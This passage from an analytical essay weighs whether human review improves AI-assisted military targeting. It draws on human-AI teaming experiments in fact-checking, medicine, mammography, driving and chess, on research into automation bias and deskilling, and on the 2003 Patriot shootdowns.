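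In the brigade's case, the analyst has photographs from the day before, and the legal adviser may learn who lives in the farmhouse. Engineers could also give the software those photographs, which would shrink the analyst's advantage. The reviewer in the model doesn't have to be human, either. A second program that used radar could veto nominations from one that used video. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyzes accept-or-reject decisions by groups made up entirely of AI systems, with a separate penalty for each kind of error. Accuracy is therefore a reason to use a human reviewer only if that person has information or judgment that the army cannot readily supply to another machine.

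### Dividing decisions between people and AI

An army can have people review only some of a machine's decisions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested ways of dividing work between people and an AI in an online experiment where participants judged whether factual statements were true. The AI estimated the probability that each statement was true. When its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, participants would have done better to follow it. When its estimate was 50 percent, participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the AI.

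The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest. With this policy, 74.9 percent of answers were correct, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI alone and 72.3 percent when people decided every case with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated what would happen with a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, by combining its answers with the human responses they had already measured. The AI alone would get 86.4 percent of cases right, and people deciding every case with its help would get 83.0 percent. Giving people only the most uncertain 13.9 percent of cases would raise accuracy to 86.7 percent. By this measure, people add almost nothing to a strong AI's accuracy, and they reduce it if they decide every case.

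But the fact-checking experiment counted both kinds of error equally and let participants override any of the AI's judgments. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, software should not attack alone unless it is more than about 95 percent sure that the target is lawful. The hardest decisions then lie near 95 percent instead of 50 percent. If the software rates a proposed target 90 percent likely to be a launcher, the experiment would treat that as a confident case, but in targeting it would need either rejection or review.

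Dividing the work this way also requires software that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. The Belgrade target file contained no warning that the location was uncertain, and the reviewers assumed the location was accurate. A system that sent people only the doubtful files would have passed that one without human review.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests another division of labor. It proves that, without further assumptions, any reliable rule for combining several predictions must essentially follow one predictor, though a second can handle "obvious" cases. A reviewer might reject a nomination only on seeing a red cross on the roof or children beside the vehicle. This reviewer might catch just 20 percent of wrong nominations but reject only 0.5 percent of good ones. With f at 1 percent, there would be about 2.5 missed targets per wrong strike averted,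 a quarter of the figure in the second row of the table. Reducing mistaken rejections can therefore matter more than catching more errors.

The reviewer's effort may also depend on who has the final say. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organization that gives final authority to either a person or an AI. The AI finds the best option with a fixed probability, while the person is more likely to find a good one with more effort. If the AI has authority, the person's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so the person generally works less hard. Effort also falls as the AI improves, whoever has authority. A nearly perfect AI should have final authority, but if the AI is weaker, the organization may do better to leave authority with the person. In some cases the organization even gains from using a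 less reliable AI than it could have, because the person then works harder.

If targeting staff respond in this way, c falls along with f, and the downside of review grows faster than the first two rows of the table suggest. But in the basic version of Athey and colleagues' model, a person who has found no good option accepts the AI's recommendation, or does nothing if the AI has none. A targeting officer may be confident and wrong, so the authority that encourages the officer to look harder can also lead to wrong strikes. Giving the officer only a veto removes that danger but may give the officer less reason to look for targets the software has missed.

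## Do human-AI teams beat AI alone in other high-stakes fields?

Nobody has published how often a real targeting staff catches a machine's errors or rejects its good targets. Other fields offer better data, from hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. The most useful ones measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. The team achieves augmentation if it does better than the people alone, and synergy if it also does better than the AI alone. A trial that never tests the AI alone can show augmentation, but it can't show whether removing the person would have improved the result. A contest between people and an AI shows which is better alone, but not how well they would do together.

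### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 74 papers, selected from 5,126 using criteria that included reporting all three measurements. The papers covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes. Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

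| Experiments | Team compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People better alone | People alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | AI alone | −0.54 |
| AI better alone | People alone | +0.74 |
| Decision tasks | Whichever was better alone | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | Whichever was better alone | +0.19 (not significant) |

On average, AI helped people, but the team still did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on whether that was the person or the AI. If machines identify targets better than soldiers do, as advocates of autonomous weapons expect, these experiments suggest that AI assistance would make soldiers much more accurate, but still less accurate than the machine alone. Targeting is also a decision task, the kind in which teams did worse.

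One study tested people on two tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and people with the AI 69 percent, so the AI did best by itself. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent, so the team did better than either alone.

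Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. They did not test this explanation, but a simple calculation is consistent with it. If the people's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 88 percent of the hotel reviews and 95 percent of the birds. The bird team came close to 95 percent. The hotel team could have beaten the AI by up to about 15 points but scored four points below it, as we would expect if its members could not tell which answers to keep.

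The averages are less informative about a reviewer who can only veto the AI's choice. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, so people could wrongly change the AI's answer in either direction. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be chance. Across all the experiments, about 98 percent of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between experiments instead of sampling noise, so the overall average is a poor forecast for any particular system.

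### Practice, feedback and newer models

Most of the participants had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten studies had any conditions in which participants were later shown the right answer. Synergy averaged +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

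The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy was about +0.3 for explanations with feedback and −0.31 for explanations without it. One plausible reading is that an explanation makes any answer more persuasive, and that people need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the ten studies may account for the gap. In three studies with detailed data, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were if they had informative signals to learn from. Learning to defer can bring a team up to the AI's level, but cannot by itself take the team above it.

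These experiments mostly predate today's language models. In October 2026 the original researchers released an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and includes almost none of the earlier studies. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, with small audits by the researchers and by a second AI. Across 420 papers, augmentation was +0.53. Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and their average synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outliers.

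The two analyses cover different tasks and their margins of error overlap, so the difference between −0.23 and −0.35 is not evidence of a trend. The update does strengthen an earlier hint that teams do better when people and AI handle different parts of the job, which supports dividing decisions between them over having a person look at everything. However, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the result as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

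### Doctors who use language models

Medicine has randomized trials with trained professionals, and in the best-known one, physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases and let half the physicians use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer scored the physicians' reasoning. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

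Part of that gap may come from how people used the chatbot. The researchers had refined their GPT-4 prompt, while the physicians wrote their own, often with little experience. Targeting software that marks vehicles on a screen would not have this problem. But a 2023 radiology experiment found a more general problem. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes it, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

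A better procedure can recover much of the loss. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 physicians on the same kind of cases, with a version of GPT-4 that listed where its diagnosis agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, against 75 percent with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the paper's results and 90 percent in its abstract, and neither team's score differed significantly from the AI's. The transcripts also suggested that when the physician went first, the AI's analysis drifted toward the physician's answer, despite instructions to keep it independent. An army that wants two independent opinions would therefore have to hide the person's opinion from the software as well as the software's from the person.

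Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, though some of the gain may come from looking at each question twice. The paper's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

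We can compare these results by the share of the AI's advantage that people gain when it assists them. If assisted people score halfway between unaided people and the AI, that share is half.

| Task | People alone | Assisted people | AI alone | Share of the AI's advantage captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| Diagnosis with an ordinary chatbot (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
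| Diagnosis, physician first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Diagnosis, AI first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

In the earlier worked example, unaided humans made 15 wrong strikes per 100 attacks, assisted humans made 6 and the autonomous weapon made 5. This assumes that assisted humans capture 90 percent of the weapon's improvement over unaided humans, a higher share than any in the table. If they captured only 70 percent, they would make 8 wrong strikes, and the weapon would make three fewer than they did, not one fewer.

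Many newer results leave out one of the three measurements. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned physicians to diagnose rare diseases with internet search alone or with search and a specialized AI. Those with the AI were right 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for those without it. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows large augmentation but can't test for synergy. Physicians with the AI also reported high confidence in 65.9 percent of the cases they got wrong, compared with 27.1 percent for those without it. On a targeting staff, the legal adviser or commander would find it harder to catch an analyst's mistake if the analyst was confident.

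News reports tend to feature contests between AI and humans. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, such a large lead makes synergy less likely, but the comparison did not test for synergy. Reviews of clinical teams have found little synergy so far. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In those that tested clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, the teams did not consistently beat the AI. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarizes an analysis of 52 clinical studies that had a similar result and found that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones.

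### Screening programs that reorganized the work

The best results in medicine come from a trial that used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In Sweden's breast-screening program, two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

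*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, while their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Having only one radiologist read a mammogram might have let dangerous cancers through. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), which gives the trial's final results, counts the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12 percent reduction could be due to chance, but the trial established that the AI-supported program was not appreciably worse.

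In MASAI, radiologists with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for radiologists without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. For targeting, these two rates are more informative than a single accuracy score because they show that better perception and a better division of labor can find more real targets without more false alarms. However, MASAI did not test the AI alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists improved on it.

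Medicine also has a case of full autonomy. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its output. It caught 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of healthy patients, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator. A specialist can still correct a false alarm before anyone operates, so the software resembles a system that nominates targets more than a weapon that attacks them.

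### Supervised and driverless cars

Driving may be the clearest case in which a person supervising a machine does worse than either a careful driver or full automation. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), many of them employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with the records of human drivers in the same cities. They estimated that the driverless cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but the margin of error is wide because such crashes are rare.

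Partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, has no comparable record. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. That year, the American road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after linking drivers' foreseeable misuse of it to at least 13 fatal crashes. The regulator concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive.

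Neither comparison uses the same software with and without a human supervisor. Waymo's cars have more sensors than most private cars and keep to areas the company has mapped in detail, while people use partial automation mainly on highways. Some of Waymo's lead must come from these differences. The evidence is therefore stronger for a warning about on-the-loop control than for a general claim that people make automation worse.

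Reversing the roles works much better. With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the machine intervenes only when a collision is close. The Insurance Institute has found that cars with this feature have about half as many rear-end crashes. Lewis and Ilachinski propose an equivalent for targeting, software that warns a human attacker about an unexpected person or a red cross. Waymo also gives people a limited role, with remote staff providing guidance when a car requests it in a confusing situation. A car can usually slow down or stop while it waits for an answer, but a weapon can wait only if a delay in firing is acceptable.

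### Forecasting and chess

In forecasting, AI caught up with the best people within about a year. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. Their lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines.

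These are contests too, and a tie between people and AI does not mean that the people have nothing to add. Suppose a person and an AI both make unbiased estimates with errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Averaging the two estimates reduces the mean squared error to (1 + ρ)/2 of what either achieves alone. With a correlation of 0.8, that is a 10 percent improvement. If the AI becomes more accurate than the person, the best weighted average gives the person a positive weight only when

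ρ < (typical error of the AI) / (typical error of the person)

Once the AI's errors are half the size of the person's, giving weight to the person's estimate helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. As the AI improves, the person's estimate can therefore stop being useful even if the person's skill stays the same.

In chess, people with computers could still beat computers alone for some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 1998 match in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their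 win more to their skill at directing the computers and checking them against each other than to their strength as players.

Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, almost every game is now a draw, so any human contribution would be hard to detect in the results. The 2005 tournament, still often cited in favor of human-machine teams, took place when programs had weaknesses that a good operator could spot.

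### What carries over to targeting

The most transferable finding is that how well a team does depends on who is better alone and how the work is divided. Both would have to be measured in the conditions of a particular war, and an enemy will try to change those conditions. Mammography has no adversary, and a chess opponent must follow fixed rules with every piece in view. An army that discovers that the other side's software overlooks launchers under a certain kind of netting can put that netting on every launcher within weeks. The software may then go from better than the analysts to worse, which would replace the condition in which teams lost in the experiments with the one in which they gained. The change could also go the other way, because people can fall for decoys too.

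Targeting staffs also often get poorer feedback than people in these other fields. A chess player learns the result when the game ends, and a forecaster learns it when the question closes. Even the MASAI researchers could find the missed cancers by waiting up to two years. A targeting staff often sees only a damaged building from above and may never learn who was inside. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, so staffs may have more trouble than laboratory participants learning when the software is wrong. Developers face the same difficulty, so a high accuracy figure for the AI alone is as suspect as a commander's confidence in the staff. Training on past strikes with well-investigated outcomes would help both staffs and developers, as far as such cases exist.

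Experiments also need correct answers to score against. Goh and colleagues used real patients' cases, and their graders still had to settle disagreements about how good an answer was. In targeting, even a long investigation may not settle whether a man with a rifle was a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals. If developers treat the staff's past decisions as correct, software that copies the staff's mistakes will get a perfect score, and a reviewer who corrects one will be marked wrong.

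Finally, most of these experiments treat all errors as equally bad, but the dermatology study's counts can be used to weigh them differently. The AI was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those. It was right in 644, and they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those. Their final answers were therefore less accurate than the AI's. If each decision had been a proposed attack, and each departure from the AI's answer a veto, the physicians would have prevented 31 wrong strikes but missed 67 targets. That would be worthwhile if a wrong strike were more than about 2.2 times as bad as a missed target. If the AI were wrong only 1 percent of the time, and the physicians corrected and wrongly overrode it at the same rates, a wrong strike would have to be about 31 times as bad.

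The physicians were also worse at catching the AI's errors when its evidence looked convincing. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, but a targeting error would resemble the second group if a truck's pipes really did look like launch tubes.

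## Why does human supervision weaken as machines improve?

In the earlier model of review, the reviewer caught a fixed share of the software's errors, however rare they became. Real supervisors often catch a smaller share as errors become rarer. They check less, get less practice, and have fewer chances to learn how the machine fails. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others. Even while supervision gets worse, fewer wrong strikes may get through because the software makes fewer errors.

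### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in factories and aircraft. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they can't automate. The operator's remaining job is to notice when something has gone wrong, work out why, and take over.

Automation also leaves the operator less prepared for that job. Manual skills fade without use. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

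An organization installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more data than the person can follow, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The task is more feasible for a reviewer with separate information, who can object to a strike without retracing the software's reasoning.

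*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extends the argument to machine learning. Endsley's "automation conundrum" holds that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. The conundrum predicts that supervision will get worse as AI gets better, so it doesn't depend on her judgment that AI was "still not that intelligent", which has dated quickly.

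### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Complacency, or checking a machine too little, appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid.

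Better software gives people more reason to stop checking. Suppose an analyst reviews 50 target nominations a day and catches half the errors. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong, the analyst catches two or three errors a day. If 0.1 percent are wrong, the analyst catches about one every 40 days. Nearly every check then confirms that the software was right, so checking less carefully seems reasonable.

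People also rely on a machine's answer even when they check it. Endsley describes how they start from the AI's recommendation and then look for evidence about it, which tends to confirm the recommendation.

People can also trust a machine too little, and the physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues made both mistakes. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Improving a machine doesn't guarantee that people will trust it, and ignoring its advice does more harm when that advice is more often right.

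### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching images for something rare miss it more often than they would if it were common. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues brought this low-prevalence effect to wide attention in the 2000s. Caruso, Fox and colleagues report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that making the item rarer can by itself raise the share missed from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern. For someone reviewing an AI's nominations, the rare item is a wrong nomination, such as a farm truck in a long list of real launchers, and it becomes rarer as the software improves.

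The main explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare item, although they can still recognize it about as well. They therefore also raise fewer false alarms. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of wrong nominations and rejects 10 percent of good ones. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object and catches only 65 percent of wrong nominations, signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgments, predicts that the share of good ones rejected will also fall, to about 1.5 percent. If 1 percent of nominations are wrong, the reviewer now rejects about two good nominations for each wrong one caught, instead of 11. This change increases total harm only if a wrong strike is more than about 34 times as bad as a missed target.

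*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes missed rare targets mainly to lapses of attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for items that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of images. If a reviewer's mind wanders and they approve whatever is on the screen, they avert fewer wrong strikes and mistakenly reject fewer good targets, both by the same proportion. They therefore still lose 11 good targets for each wrong strike averted.

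It is unclear how strong the effect would be in targeting. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and immature blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each image whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead reported the rare category too readily. Targeting staffs seldom get prompt feedback, which may partly protect them from the effect. With more feedback they would learn when the software is wrong, but they would also learn that it is rarely wrong, which could strengthen the effect.

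### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Nineteen experienced doctors at four centers began using software that highlights possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

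A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
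|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting point. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but it studied only six doctors. These results make loss of skill a plausible risk but don't show how large or common it is.

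The risk may be greater in targeting. The doctors still had to examine every patient, even with the software, while an analyst who only approves a list may stop searching raw video and has less reason to search it as the list improves. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills from years of manual work, which their successors may never acquire. An army could therefore automate a task and see no loss of skill until its first supervisors leave.

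### Loss of understanding

People can supervise a machine well only if they know roughly when it is likely to fail. Endsley argues that machine learning makes failures harder to predict, because a learned system has no readable rules and an update can change its behavior without users noticing. Better software also fails less often, so users see fewer examples of its limits.

People are also poor judges of how much they know about a situation, and someone who wrongly feels well informed has no reason to look harder. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness had very little relation to their measured awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent.

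Endsley also cites 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. These accidents show that such confusion can be deadly, but not that automation made flying more dangerous, since the count leaves out accidents that automation prevented.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, later led the Army's study of how its crews had performed. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are harder to identify. The original guidance was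 for crews not to use automatic mode. But after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, which some scientists disputed, the Army came to trust that mode and reduced its crews' training and experience.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The descending Tornado met the software's criteria, which were broad enough to cover many such missiles worldwide. The Patriot crew saw the missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply, and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

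The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft.

The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. American investigators found no negligence by the crew (American Forces Press Service,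 2004).

Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before Patriot fired. On April 2 the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, a report Hawley attributes to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker found a Navy F/A-18.

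Central Command gave a different account, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, two batteries and a command center each mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident because their reports matched, and the center ordered the launch. The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. The second look failed in Hawley's account because the officer did not know or had forgotten what the order would do, and in Central Command's because people treated one another's mistakes as confirmation.

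Patriot was also good at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, reported that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of them, or roughly one in 20,000. Yet those two made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements. Crews could watch thousands of flights without seeing a serious error, even though errors were common in the few cases when Patriot fired.

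Ding (2024) blames the software's development more than the crews or the Army's culture, citing a disconnect between the contractors who built it and the soldiers who used it. The broad missile criteria support this view, and Hawley also traces the crews' failings to decisions that designers and commanders made years earlier. Prewar tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army assumed crews would make up for this but never tested whether they could. Similar errors occurred in a 2006 test of upgraded software.

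Distrust then created another danger. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. The danger didn't materialize because there were no more missiles to shoot down.

### When total errors still fall

A defender of automation can reply that better software may still reduce the number of wrong strikes, even if human review weakens. In the earlier notation, f × (1 − c) × N wrong strikes get past the reviewer. If 10 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, 50 wrong strikes get through. If better software cuts the share of wrong nominations to 1 percent and the reviewer stops catching any, the number falls to 10.

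The better the reviewer was, the more the software must improve to make up for losing review entirely. It must cut its errors by more than half if the reviewer caught half of them, and by more than 90 percent if the reviewer caught 90 percent.

The improvement must also last when conditions change. Endsley describes the "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can lead to worse failures in unusual situations. Suppose a reviewer becomes less alert with the better software and catches only 10 percent of its errors, so that 9 wrong strikes per 1,000 nominations get through in ordinary conditions. If new enemy decoys then made 30 percent of nominations wrong with either version of the software, this reviewer would let through 270 wrong strikes per 1,000, compared with 150 for the more alert reviewer using the older software. But the older software would lead to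 fewer wrong strikes overall only if more than about a quarter of all nominations were made while the decoys were in use.

More attacks could also cancel the gain, as in the earlier worked example. Here, attacking about six times as many targets would be enough.

A reviewer who can only veto strikes cannot add wrong ones, so weak supervision does not by itself make an AI-assisted human worse than an autonomous weapon. The danger is that an army, expecting a person to catch the errors, will field software it would consider too unreliable to attack alone. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

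## How has AI-assisted targeting performed in experiments and in war?

A few experiments have simulated part of a targeting job, and armies in two recent wars have reportedly used decision-support systems on a large scale. The experiments show a lot about how people respond to a machine's advice, but no study public by early December 2026 appears to have measured unaided people, a working targeting system alone, and people using that system on the same task. The evidence from war concerns real strikes, but most of it comes from anonymous officials, and it includes very few counts.

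### Who follows the machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After an initial answer, some participants saw a suggestion from an AI and others saw one from a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser appeared.

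People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how overconfident the participants were, and whether the adviser, human or AI, was described as highly competent.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public, but if soldiers respond the same way, a short introductory course on AI could replace too little trust with too much. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge of AI rather than assigning it at random, so something correlated with that knowledge may explain part of the pattern. The experiment also tested only how people respond to advice, so it can't show whether an autonomous weapon would have identified more of the aircraft correctly.

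In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice. Across two experiments, 558 people played the operator of an armed drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike, and urged them to treat the task as real. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians and either fire a missile or withdraw. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could reconsider.

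When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and did so about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on their first answers to about 50 percent on their final answers.

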